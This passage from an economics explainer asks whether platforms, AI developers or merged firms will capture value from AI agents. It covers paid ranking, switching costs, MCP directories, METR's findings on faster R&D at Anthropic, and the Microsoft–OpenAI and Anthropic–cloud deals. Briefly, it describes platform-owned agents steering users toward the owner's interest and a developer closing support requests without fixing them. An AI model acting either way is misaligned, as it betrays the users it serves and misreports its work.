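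Over 20,000 rounds, the platform and the sellers learned by trial and error, without communicating, which choices earned them the most. Affonso ran the simulation 100 times and measured consumers' benefit (the quality of the chosen product minus its price) over the last 40 percent of the rounds.

| Who adapted | Consumers' benefit | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody; the platform ranked by quality | 0.303 | |
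| Sellers only | 0.333 | 9.6% higher |
| Platform only | 0.222 | 27.0% lower |
| Platform and sellers | 0.191 | 37.1% lower |

If the two separate effects had simply added up, consumers would have lost 17.4 percent. They lost 19.7 percentage points more than that, because paid ranking lifted poor products to the top of the list, where pushy descriptions work best. Under ranking by quality, the same descriptions did no harm. Better sellers had higher margins and spent more on their descriptions, so a polished description was a sign of a good product.

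Affonso also ran a test that fixed the weight of payments in the ranking and let only the sellers learn. Consumers were better off at every weight up to two-thirds. When payments alone decided the ranking, sellers' tactics cut consumers' benefit by 69.2 percent. With an agent that judged only quality and price, the extra loss from the combination fell from 19.7 points to 0.7. When people could overrule half of the agent's choices, they were still 15.1 percent worse off than in the fair market.

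These figures show that the mechanism can work, but they are a poor guide to its size. The simulated agent is a formula, not a language model, and it gives far more weight to a product's place in the list than to its quality and price. Affonso took that weighting from tests of 2025 models, and newer agents may be harder to steer. The simulated platform also earns money only from sellers' payments, and its shoppers can't leave. A real marketplace that kept selling bad shoes would lose some shoppers, and an independent agent could check other shops. On the other hand, the simulated agent always sees all six products, whereas a real platform can leave a product out.

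Affonso's least prominent result may matter most for who keeps the gains. The platform made only modest profits from steering the agent and destroyed considerably more value than it collected. Control over ranking lets a platform influence what people buy, but the platform may not earn enough from that influence to replace lost advertising income.

### Agents bundled with what people already use

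Some of the platforms' critics also expect them to keep their position, and see this as a danger. Max von Thun, whose argument about lock-in and bundling appears above, directs the European arm of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies. He concedes that the market for agents is still competitive, but expects that to change because the large firms bundle their agents, restrict rivals' access to their products and buy up potential challengers. He also warns that users can't tell whether an agent is acting for them or for its owner. The title of the institute report he co-wrote, *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway*, summarizes his forecast. *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent* (Colville, 2026) presents the same research and treats a monopoly or an oligopoly as a possible outcome.

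Bundling helps partly because agents are expensive to run. According to *AI agents*, a July 2026 opinion from France's competition regulator, the Autorité de la concurrence, an agent works in several steps and costs much more per request than a chatbot. A company with a phone or advertising business can cover those costs with income from that business while it attracts users. The regulator found that starting an agent business is easier than training a model, because a newcomer can use someone else's model, but that growing the business is hard without an operating system, browser or messaging app to reach people through.

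According to the same opinion, however, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together held more than 84 percent of the market for AI agents, which is the hardest figure for this view to explain. Google had Search and Android to help it, but OpenAI and Anthropic had no older platform. ChatGPT reportedly had more than 100 million monthly users by January 2023, within months of its launch and long before most platform firms had a comparable product. The Autorité de la concurrence published its figure two months before Meta launched Muse, whose quick start suggests that bundling may still change the ranking. In Teece's terms, distribution would start to matter once the design of agents had settled, but the companies that are ahead at that point may have distribution of their own.

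Wheeler's warning is broader, covering AI developers as much as platforms. He argues that the big internet companies grew by using the openness of the early internet, then denied that openness to later competitors, and that they are now doing the same with data, computing power and models. *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026) describes how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compete with the start-ups that pay to use their models. The owner of a model can squeeze the businesses that depend on it, just as the owner of an app store can.

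There is also evidence that nobody has to own the agent's position. FitzGerald (2026), in *OpenClaw Shows AI Agents Don't Need to Be Vertically Integrated*, describes an open-source agent by the developer Peter Steinberger. OpenClaw keeps a user's memory and preferences on the user's own machine and manages the connections to email and calendar there. The user can change the underlying model with a one-line command without losing anything. Several Chinese companies and Nvidia have since released their own versions.

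OpenClaw makes AI models easier to swap, as the platforms want, but it also shows that personal context can be kept outside their services. The platforms would still control some access, because an agent on someone's laptop can only read their WhatsApp messages or shop on Amazon if Meta and Amazon let it.

### If AI can replace the complementary asset

Teece's argument depends on the complementary asset staying scarce. Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge that new technology can lower an asset's value as well as raise it. Their examples concern computing power, which matters less when researchers find cheaper ways to train or adapt a model. They also allow that the decisive assets may not exist yet, and that companies not yet founded may own them.

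This problem threatens the platform's $5 in the earlier example, which it earned because its version of the feature knew more about the user than the independent app did. If an agent could gather the same knowledge by reading the user's email with permission, the app would also be worth $90 and the platform's $5 would disappear. Amazon faces a similar problem with Muse. Mint's *Amazon doesn’t want Meta’s AI agent to shop on its site* argues that if people shopped through Muse, Amazon would become a "faceless logistics company" to them. It would keep its warehouses, which are much harder to replace than a web page, but it could lose its advertising income.

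Teece used IBM's personal computer as an example of success, but IBM's distribution, which had looked scarce in 1984, turned out to be easier to replace than the operating system it bought from Microsoft. The 1981 machine contained nothing very advanced, and IBM had shipped more than 500,000 by the end of 1984. Microsoft was a small supplier when it won the contract, which gave it credibility. Other manufacturers learned to copy the computer, and all of them needed Microsoft's software. IBM eventually sold its PC business, while Microsoft became one of the largest companies in the world.

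Garicano and Saa-Requejo say their argument would be hurt most if AI developers gained the kind of feedback loop that let Google beat Microsoft in search, where more searches produced better results, which attracted more searches. They doubt that this can happen in most industries, because customers keep their own data and usually forbid developers to train on it. They make an exception for coding, and call a model that improves itself the extreme case. If self-improvement carried one developer so far ahead that its rivals' models were worth $40 against its $100, the platform would be in the right-hand column of the table, however many users it had. The developer could also decide not to sell the model to platforms and offer its own products instead.

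## The view that AI developers will displace the platforms

People who expect AI developers to displace the platforms have two routes in mind. Developers might win users and workplaces with products that are hard to leave, or a single developer might get so far ahead that people go wherever its model is, and owning the phone or the shop matters little. A developer can sell its own products without such a lead. OpenAI has long earned most of its revenue from ChatGPT, not from companies that pay to use its models, and Anthropic has its own coding agent, Claude Code.

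### Why developers want to be more than suppliers

Narayanan and Kapur, in *Up the Stack*, begin with the same price war that worries Garicano and Saa-Requejo. Economists call it the Bertrand paradox when competition pushes prices close to cost. Few real markets meet its conditions, but the two Princeton scholars think the market for model output comes unusually close. At least three developers make similar models at similar cost, customers can compare them on hundreds of public tests, and routing software makes it easy to switch. Railroads, by comparison, were protected from such competition in towns that only one line served.

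High volume wouldn't make up for low margins. Narayanan and Kapur cite estimates that companies will invest $4–8 trillion in AI infrastructure by the early 2030s. At a profit margin of 5 percent, which is higher than most airlines earn, companies would need $16–32 trillion in annual revenue to earn that back in five years. The upper figure is about a quarter of the world's annual output.

They also looked at six industries that built expensive infrastructure: railroads, electricity, telecommunications, aviation, cloud computing and chip manufacturing. Most of the gains went to the businesses that used the infrastructure. American railroad capital returned an estimated 15 percent a year up to 1860, counting indirect returns, while demand outran capacity. Then the network filled out, competition cut margins and many lines went bankrupt. In the late 1990s, telecom companies expanded fiber network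 capacity 186,000-fold in seven years. Prices crashed, and about $2 trillion of market value disappeared. Airlines typically keep 2 to 4 percent of revenue as profit.

Cloud computing and chip manufacturing avoided becoming commodity businesses. Cloud companies made it costly to leave, with services that tie customers in, fees for moving data out and contracts with spending commitments. TSMC became almost the only manufacturer of the most advanced chips. Narayanan and Kapur conclude that AI developers need either lock-in or a near-monopoly, and they expect lock-in. The biggest winners from lock-in in the cloud were Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

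Six industries are a small sample, and Mihir Kshirsagar, a colleague of theirs, thinks regulation was the main reason that railroads, electric companies and telecoms kept so little of the value they created. If he is right, AI developers with unregulated prices could keep more than the comparison suggests.

### Products that are hard to leave

The most ambitious product that developers have in mind is a "digital worker", an agent that joins a team and does a job. Narayanan and Kapur think that Anthropic's Claude Tag, launched in June 2026, may be the first from a major AI company. An agent that handled a manufacturer's disputes with suppliers for two years would learn things that nobody else writes down, such as which suppliers will take back a faulty part without an argument and which manager wants to approve every refund. An equally capable model from another developer would have to learn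 all of this again unless the manufacturer could export the agent's memory. Developers could also earn more from digital workers, which compete for the money a company spends on wages, because that is far more than it spends on software.

Some switching costs come from the people who use the AI. Employees who stop doing a task may lose the skill. Users also get attached to a model's tone, and their complaints led OpenAI to bring back GPT-4o after withdrawing it. Buyers often can't judge the quality of advice or writing even after they receive it, so they tend to stay with a name they trust, as they do with lawyers.

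Narayanan and Kapur are frank about the obstacles:

- Much of the data that an agent would need sits in systems run by Salesforce, SAP and Workday.
- Large customers will insist on terms that let them leave.
- OpenAI's earlier marketplace, the GPT Store, was unsuccessful.
- Charging for results invites cheating on both sides. If a developer earns a fee for each support request it resolves, customers will pack several problems into one request, and the developer will close requests without fixing anything.
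- Microsoft can fold an assistant into an Office subscription that a company already pays for, so it seems to cost nothing. OpenAI and Anthropic have to win new spending, and they often rent computers from the companies they are competing with.

Microsoft could sell digital workers too, and its Scout agent already builds a memory of how its user works. Narayanan and Kapur make a good case that lasting profits will come from products rather than model output. Their case that today's AI developers will earn those profits is weaker, and they themselves say that the developers are most vulnerable to Microsoft in selling AI-based business software.

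### Directories of tools as the next app stores

An AI developer that wants people to use other companies' services through its assistant has to connect the assistant to those services. In November 2024 Anthropic introduced an open standard for this, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which OpenAI, Google and Microsoft have since adopted. With MCP, a shoe shop can build one connection that lets any compatible assistant search its stock. All four companies now run directories of tools or agents, and in July 2026 Business Standard compared the contest between them to the early days of app stores.

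| Company | Where the directory is | What it lists | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex | Plugins, including apps from companies such as Spotify and Booking.com | Users in some markets can pay inside the chat |
| Anthropic | Claude's apps, Claude Code and its programming interface | Connectors to tools such as Notion, Canva and Figma | No payment system for selling connectors |
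| Google | Gemini Enterprise, for companies | An organization's own agents, tools and MCP connections | Also supports models from Anthropic and others |
| Microsoft | Microsoft 365 Copilot and Teams | Agents that companies build with Microsoft's tools | Sits inside software that employees already use |

Someone who wants running shoes picks a shop's app from the icons in an app store, but ChatGPT can pick the shop for them. This would put OpenAI in a stronger position than Apple, because the buyer might never learn which shops ChatGPT had passed over. OpenAI also has a checkout, and Apple collects its commission on payments.

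The shared standard, MCP, works against this. An iPhone app doesn't run on an Android phone, so the apps that developers wrote for Apple gave people a reason to buy iPhones. But a shop that has built one MCP connection can offer it to every assistant. By one industry estimate, there are more than 10,000 public MCP servers. Many people also use ChatGPT on a phone, where they reach OpenAI's directory through an app distributed by Apple's or Google's store.

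### What agents do to a middleman's margin

Even if no directory becomes as powerful as the App Store, agents could still hurt the platforms by making it easy to shop around. Chen (2026), in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, models this for intermediaries, businesses that earn money by standing between buyers and sellers. An intermediary's margin has two parts:

m = m₀ + γφ

Here m₀ is what it earns from logistics and other real services, φ is friction (the trouble of searching, comparing and switching), and γ is how much the margin rises with friction. Chen assumes that friction shrinks exponentially as AI becomes more capable, so each equal step in capability removes the same fraction of the remaining friction.

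Suppose a shop keeps $20 on a pair of shoes. It earns $12 by storing and delivering them and handling returns, and $8 because friction keeps most shoppers from checking other shops. If each step in AI capability halves that friction, the $8 falls to $4, then $2, then $1, and the margin falls to $16, $14 and $13. It approaches $12 but never drops below it. Chen adds that regulation, trust, contracts and brands keep some friction in place. If they protect $3 of the original $8, the margin stops falling at $15.

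Chen roughly estimates that friction accounts for 60 to 80 percent of the margin on travel booking and on software sold per user, such as Salesforce's. For legal services and financial advice, the estimate is 30 to 50 percent, and licensing rules protect part of it. Chen presents the model as a stress test rather than a forecast. The same reasoning suggests that Amazon is less vulnerable than Meta because it has warehouses.

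*The Coasean Singularity?*, by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, is named for the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that the cost of using markets explains much about how firms are organized. The five economists, one of whom works for Amazon, expect AI agents to cut these costs sharply. Because an agent's time costs almost nothing, it can read every review, ask dozens of sellers for a quote, and start negotiating over a summer rental more than a year ahead.

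They also expect capable agents to resist uninformative advertising and page designs that nudge shoppers toward choices that benefit the shop. The evidence so far is mixed, since models in the shopping benchmark Affonso used still favored products near the top of a list.

Shahidi and colleagues distinguish a "bring-your-own" agent, which follows a user's instructions across different shops, from a "bowling-shoe" agent, which a platform provides to its customers. A bowling-shoe agent may work better on its home platform because it has access to the platform's own data and tools, but it can also steer users toward choices that benefit the platform. Chen's model fits bring-your-own agents best. If most people use the platform's own agent, friction may fall much less.

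Another reason for doubt is that many economists predicted the internet would eliminate price differences between sellers, and it mostly didn't. One possible reason is that people's time became more valuable as they became more productive, so searching was still often not worth the time. That wouldn't apply to AI agents. But when products differ, easier searching can raise prices, because each buyer finds something closer to what they want and is less willing to switch. Sellers can also make their prices harder to compare.

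AI developers also might not capture the margin that platforms lose. Shahidi and colleagues point out that agents cost almost nothing to copy, which limits what their owners can charge. Companies might give agents away and fund them with advertising, or bundle them with phones or delivery services. Apple and Amazon are better placed to do that than Anthropic.

### When a developer can do without the platform

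Suppose the feature from the earlier example, worth $100 per user on a platform with the best model, now depends heavily on the user's messages and calendar. The developer's own app can't access these, so it delivers only $85. The platform adds at most $15, and it can't expect to keep more than that while users have the app as an alternative. If the developer and the platform stop working together, which of them suffers depends on the quality of the next-best model.

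| Value per user | Next-best model close behind | Next-best model far behind |
|---|---|---|
| Platform with the best model | $100 | $100 |
| Developer's own app, with the best model | $85 | $85 |
| Platform with the next-best model | $90 | $40 |

In general, a developer can do without the platform once its lead over other models is worth more to users than what the platform adds, which is $15 in the table. If the next-best model is close behind, the lead is worth $10, and the platform can drop the developer and still offer something better than the developer's app. If it is far behind, the lead is worth $60, and the developer can leave and most users will follow, since its app is worth $85 to them and the platform with the next-best model is worth only $40.

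AI developers' products reduce the platform's contribution when they are hard to leave. If users let the developer's app read their email, or the app builds up a memory of its own, its value might rise from $85 to $95. A lead worth slightly more than $5 would then be enough to displace the platform. A breakthrough in AI research would widen the lead, perhaps so far that even a valuable contribution would not protect the platform.

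### How a lead could feed on itself

Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, consider whether the market for models could end up with a few winners or only one, as many platform markets did. The fast-rising cost of training frontier models reduces the number of developers a market of a given size can support, but weak network effects make a single winner less likely.

AI has another mechanism, which Korinek and Vipra call an intelligence feedback loop. A developer with better models than its competitors can use them to build the next generation faster. Its lead may keep growing as long as progress doesn't become too difficult too quickly. If a model could improve itself without human help, the leader could end up with a large monopoly.

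Faster progress alone would not lengthen the leading AI developer's head start. If a rival follows the same path six months behind and both speed up in the same way, the rival stays six months behind. At twice the old pace, though, six months contains as much progress as a year used to, so customers would see a bigger difference between the two models. The rival would fall further behind in time only if the leader had something the rival couldn't get six months later, such as more computers or a method that stayed secret.

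AI developers' leads have been short so far. In September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of other models. By November 2024, 16 developers had passed the original GPT-4 on a leaderboard that ranks models by people's votes on their answers. xAI had reached third place on that leaderboard 17 months after its founding.

### Evidence on the pace of progress

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest outside look at whether this loop has started. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent about 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. By that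 measure, Anthropic made about two years of progress at the old rate in one year.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80 percent of it to the use of AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. METR saw no major obstacle to continued progress over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion. The benchmark index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow. In informal polls, employees estimated that the latest model made them about 12 times as productive, which METR treated as very weak evidence.

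Two weeks later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's update on public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. It measures how long a skilled person needs for the tasks that a model completes half the time. This length doubled every four months in METR's original chart, and the update showed that some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

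The models did much worse when the work called for judgment. Newsroom America reports that METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI systems, and that METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing what to study next takes this kind of judgment, so the models' weakness here could hold back the loop even if they wrote all the code.

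Evidence from inside OpenAI and Google is less dramatic. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam compares the companies' data on their own AI use with forecasts based on METR's benchmark. The data suggest that real work is messier than the benchmark and that AI handles much shorter tasks in it. Between June and October, the length of internal task that OpenAI's models could complete 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly than the forecasts implied. Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration, has not released similarly detailed data, so outsiders cannot make the same comparison.

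Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, explains how a big gain in coding speed can produce a small gain in research. Suppose a researcher spends half their time coding and half on work that AI doesn't speed up. If coding becomes eight times faster, a ten-day job takes about five and a half days, so the researcher works 1.8 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the job would still take five days. This is Kwa's personal view, and others at METR disagree with it. The limit also disappears if AI learns to do the other half of the work.

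### Whether rivals would stay close

Narayanan and Kapur think it highly implausible that one developer will pull far ahead. Such a jump would have no precedent, and they note that the main methods of building models have spread through the industry almost in lockstep. They leave the full argument to a later paper, and add that many investors and officials don't want to bet on such a jump and need to plan for a world without it.

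Comparisons of released models support them, since even Meta had come within a few points of the leaders by the autumn of 2026. But these comparisons leave out unreleased models, and The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three of these between July and October. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's progress looks clearly faster only when these models are included (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors).

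Ideas may also spread more slowly than they used to. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that explaining the speed-up could give others "a road map", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic would have little reason to hide methods that its rivals already used, although a company about to go public has other reasons to be careful. Korinek and Vipra had already observed developers publishing less about their methods after the release of ChatGPT.

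Even so, METR studied only one company. If OpenAI and Google are speeding up as much as Anthropic, the frontier is moving faster but no company is pulling ahead. Narayanan and Kapur's appeal to precedent is weaker than it was, because AI that does a large part of AI research is new. Their prediction that the frontier will stay competitive is still consistent with the products customers can buy.

A clear leader in AI would also still need things that platform firms own. It could probably do without Siri or Copilot, but it would have to rent or build a huge number of data centers, and someone would still have to deliver physical goods.

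### The fall in software shares in February 2026

Investors reacted to the prospect of displacement in February 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic released new models. Within days, shares in Salesforce, Monday.com and Thomson Reuters, which all sell business software, fell by 30 percent or more, according to an AFP report in Malay Mail. Dan Ives, an analyst at the investment firm Wedbush, called the reaction "way overdone" and dismissed the idea that AI models would replace business software. Shay Boloor of the research firm Futurum thought investors were pricing in a worst case, but also expected that millions of AI agents would soon be doing work that people do now.

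A share price reflects the profits that investors expect over many years, so a small change in their expectations can change the price a lot. A simple formula values a steadily growing company at next year's profit divided by the difference between the annual return investors want and the annual growth they expect. If they want a 10 percent return and expect next year's profit of $1 billion to grow by 5 percent a year, the company is worth $20 billion. If they lower their growth forecast to 3 percent, it is worth about $14.3 billion, or 29 percent less, even though it has lost no customers.

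The fall is therefore evidence that investors had become more pessimistic about these companies' distant future, but not that customers were leaving. It is also not evidence of who would get the lost profits. AI developers might take them, Microsoft might, or customers might keep the money by having AI write their software. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was publicly traded at the time, so there was no matching rise in their share prices to look for.

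Sales figures are hard evidence, but they arrive late. Business customers often sign software contracts for several years, so a company can report healthy revenue long after its customers have started planning to do without it. For Salesforce, the most useful early signs would be how many user licenses customers renew and at what price, and how much of any lost license revenue the company makes up by charging for its own AI agents.

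## The view that platforms and AI developers will merge

If ChatGPT drew customers away from Microsoft's Office software, Microsoft would lose sales, but it owns about a quarter of OpenAI and receives part of its revenue. Amazon and Google have similar ties to Anthropic. The third view is that ties like these will grow until platforms and AI developers prosper or fail together, and that it will matter less which of them users deal with directly.

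Ties between platforms and AI developers take four main forms, which differ in who has control. With a license, a platform pays to put a developer's model in its products, as Apple does with Google's Gemini. The platform keeps the customer, but the developer decides what the next model can do and whether to renew. With a cloud supply contract, the platform rents computers to the developer, which keeps its model and customers but needs the platform's computers to serve them. With a shareholding, the platform gains when the developer becomes more valuable, but a minority stake usually gives it limited say over what the developer does. In a full merger, one management controls the model, the computers and distribution to users.

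### Microsoft's rights in OpenAI

Microsoft made its first investment in OpenAI, of $1 billion, in 2019 and was its only cloud supplier for years. That exclusivity loosened during 2025, and in October of that year OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026). OpenAI then planned to sell products on Amazon's cloud as well, which Microsoft feared would break their contract. Nadella and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly negotiated a new agreement themselves, as The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* relates. Microsoft (2026) announced the terms in April:

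- Microsoft can use OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but no longer exclusively.
- OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap, and Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share in return.
- OpenAI can sell through any cloud, although its products normally appear on Azure first.
- Microsoft remains a major shareholder.

Microsoft's stake in OpenAI fell from about 27 percent after OpenAI reorganized in October 2025 to 24 percent by September 2026. Press reports put Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue at 20 percent, which neither company has confirmed. The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) adds that the share also covers what OpenAI earns through Amazon's and Google's clouds, so Microsoft profits even when a competitor makes the sale. Particle News reports that the payments are capped at $38 billion. If both figures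 are right, the payments stop once OpenAI has earned $190 billion under the agreement. With transformative AI, OpenAI might earn that in a year or two, and that is when Microsoft would lose the most from the cap.

An earlier clause on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the companies defined as a "highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", could have hurt Microsoft much more. If OpenAI had built such a system, Microsoft would have lost access to OpenAI's technology just as it became most valuable. The April agreement removed the clause. If OpenAI declared AGI in 2028, Microsoft could keep using OpenAI's models through 2032 and collecting its share of OpenAI's revenue through 2030, or until the payments reached the cap.

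The license has two weak points. OpenAI is winding down the transfer of its frontier research, except for what Microsoft needs to sell the products, so Microsoft gets finished models but learns less about how to build the next one. This makes Microsoft's own MAI models more important. Suleyman estimates they need another year or two to reach the frontier, and the license runs until the end of 2032. The announced terms also leave open whether the license covers models that OpenAI keeps for its own use, which would matter if OpenAI's best model were one it used internally for research.

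### Amazon's and Google's ties to Anthropic

Anthropic published its listing documents in late October 2026 and updated them on November 2. Anthropic described Amazon, Google and Microsoft as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors" all at once, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. The article also gives Bloomberg's calculations of Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic.

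| | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Invested by October 2026 | About $18 billion | About $23 billion |
| Promised, on conditions | Up to $15 billion | $20 billion |
| Estimated stake, October 2026 | About 9% | At least 6.6% |
| Limit on the stake | 12% | 14.99% |

Amazon and Google can each waive their own limit. Amazon also holds notes that it could convert into roughly another 11 percent of the company. Fortune (2026) had put Google's stake at about 14 percent in June, based on court documents. Bloomberg counted options and notes that could become shares, so it shows a smaller percentage for every existing stake.

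Far more money goes the other way. Anthropic has signed contracts and leases worth $895.4 billion, nearly all for data centers and chips. Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026) lists the main suppliers, and CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, based on an earlier draft, explains the terms of the Broadcom leases.

| Supplier | Commitment | How Anthropic can get out |
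|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161 billion of leased equipment | Only after a default |
| Google | At least $121.3 billion, to July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaks the contract |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | 90 days' notice, from March 2027 |
| Amazon | $110 billion, to April 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaks the contract |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion, from November 2026 | Only if Microsoft seriously breaks the contract |

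Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not it uses the computers. About $448 billion of these commitments falls due by the end of 2030, an average of more than $100 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $68 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, so it has to keep growing quickly to pay these bills. Some of the money may never fall due, because $213.8 billion is subject to termination rights or to conditions such as financing and permits. But the total leaves out $125 billion to $150 billion of Google's chips that Anthropic expects between 2028 and 2031.

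Anthropic has designed much of its work around Amazon's and Google's chips, and says that moving to other providers would be "costly" and "time-consuming" and could make its computing less efficient. The Broadcom leases may not reduce its dependence on Google, since Broadcom produces Google's chips.

Anthropic also depends on cloud providers for sales. A company can buy Claude through its Amazon cloud account. Amazon bills the company, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic, much as Apple does with apps sold on the iPhone. Sales of this kind made up 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023.

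### Following one dollar of Anthropic's revenue

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing power and infrastructure, or 55 cents per dollar of its $16.3 billion in revenue, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*. Its fees to channel partners, which include the cloud companies, rose by $2.7 billion from a year earlier, when its whole budget for sales, marketing and partnerships was only $120 million. The fees therefore came to about 17 cents per dollar of revenue.

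| One dollar that customers pay for Claude | Cents | Public or assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure | 55 | Public |
| Fees to channel partners | 17 | Estimated from public figures |
| Part of the computing bill that goes to Amazon, Google and Microsoft | 44 | Assumed to be four-fifths |
| What the three cloud owners receive in all | 61 | Assumes that they also get all the fees |
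| Their profit on it | 13 to 30 | Assumes a 30 percent margin on the rent, and that between none and all of the fee is profit |

Even if only half of the computing bill went to the three companies, they would still receive nearly half of the dollar. Anthropic spent the remaining 28 cents, plus about 4 cents more than it earned, on everything else, including staff.

The amount cloud owners receive per dollar of Anthropic's revenue has fallen a long way. A year earlier, Anthropic was spending about two dollars on computing for every dollar of revenue. The fall then stopped. Figures in Income Magazine's *Anthropic raportează venituri trimestriale de 17 miliarde de dolari* work out at 56 or 57 cents for the first nine months of 2026, which fits with Anthropic's purchases of expensive short-term capacity that summer.

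Their fees seem to have moved the other way. Reuters calculated, in Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026), that the clouds kept about 16 cents of each dollar of Anthropic sales they made in 2025. In the first half of 2026, the fees equaled about 35 cents for each dollar of sales through clouds, more than Apple's highest App Store commission. Either the clouds had raised their share, or much of the money was going to other partners.

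### Earning rent while losing users

Through these payments, a platform can earn a lot from products that compete with its own. OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in the quarter that ended in September 2026, nearly 11 percent of Microsoft's revenue. That was more than Microsoft made from Xbox, from search and advertising, or from Windows licenses and Surface devices (Bishop, 2026, *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*). In the same quarter, Microsoft's consumer and devices division shrank by 3 percent, while the division that includes Azure and business software grew by 25 percent. AI may not have caused the decline. Revenue from Windows on new computers and from devices fell by 22 percent, and Microsoft had already said in its annual report that inventories of Windows computers were high.

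Suppose someone cancels a $20-a-month Copilot subscription and buys ChatGPT at the same price. This example assumes that each product costs $10 a month in computing power, that half of ChatGPT runs on Azure, that Azure keeps 30 percent of the rent as profit and that OpenAI has no other costs. Microsoft's 24 percent stake in OpenAI is public, while the 20 percent share of revenue that OpenAI pays Microsoft is reported but unconfirmed.

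| Microsoft's monthly profit from this person | Uses Copilot | Uses ChatGPT | Uses ChatGPT after the revenue share ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the subscription | $10.00 | | |
| Revenue share | | $4.00 | |
| Azure rent | | $1.50 | $1.50 |
| 24% of OpenAI's profit | | $1.44 | $2.40 |
| Total | $10.00 | $6.94 | $3.90 |

Microsoft is worse off with each subscriber who switches from Copilot to ChatGPT. But it also earns $6.94 from each ChatGPT subscriber who would never have bought Copilot, so it comes out ahead if OpenAI gains more than about 14 subscribers for every 10 that Copilot loses. Once the revenue share ends, the threshold rises to about 26. Microsoft's stake could also shrink further by then.

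Money from shares is less dependable than rent. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* cites a $50.5 billion increase in the value of Amazon's Anthropic shares in the second quarter of 2026, far more than Amazon's businesses earned in any quarter. Microsoft (2026) reported a $3.2 billion gain on its Anthropic investment in the same quarter. These are paper gains and can reverse. Microsoft's investment in OpenAI lost $4.8 billion in its 2025 financial year and gained $6.5 billion in the next, mostly because of how Microsoft accounted for OpenAI's reorganization.

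The income also doesn't replace what a platform learns from having users. In the example, Microsoft no longer sees what the person is working on and has a harder time selling them anything else. Apple and Meta have no large cloud business, so they would not even have the income. Integration could therefore favor Amazon, Microsoft and Google over the other platforms, however many people use an iPhone or Instagram.

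### What SpaceX bought

Elon Musk has merged a platform and an AI developer outright. His AI company xAI, which makes the Grok models, merged with the social network X, formerly Twitter, in 2025, and SpaceX bought the combined company in February 2026, according to Engadget's *SpaceX is buying AI coding startup Cursor for $60 billion*. SpaceX went public in June and two trading days later exercised an option to buy Cursor, a popular coding assistant, for $60 billion in SpaceX shares. The deal closed on August 14, according to Mint's *Elon Musk's SpaceX gears up to take on rivals OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

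Cursor had wide distribution, which is supposed to protect a company, but it relied mainly on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which both sold their own coding tools. According to The Decoder's *SpaceX bets $60 billion on Cursor to catch OpenAI and Anthropic*, more than 3,000 customers each paid Cursor at least $100,000 a year, and its annualized revenue had reached $3 billion by the end of April. Engadget reports that a planned $2 billion of new funding would not have been enough for it to break even. SpaceX could offer Cursor the chips to train its own models, and in return got what it called "distribution to expert software engineers", as quoted in WSOC-TV's *SpaceX buys AI coding startup Cursor for $60 billion* (2026).

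Cursor's sale supports the integration view better than the other two views. Cursor had customers but no frontier model or data centers, and it sold itself to a company that had computers and wanted customers. But Cursor was only about four years old, and its users were programmers, who can change tools easily, while Apple and Microsoft have much more to rely on.

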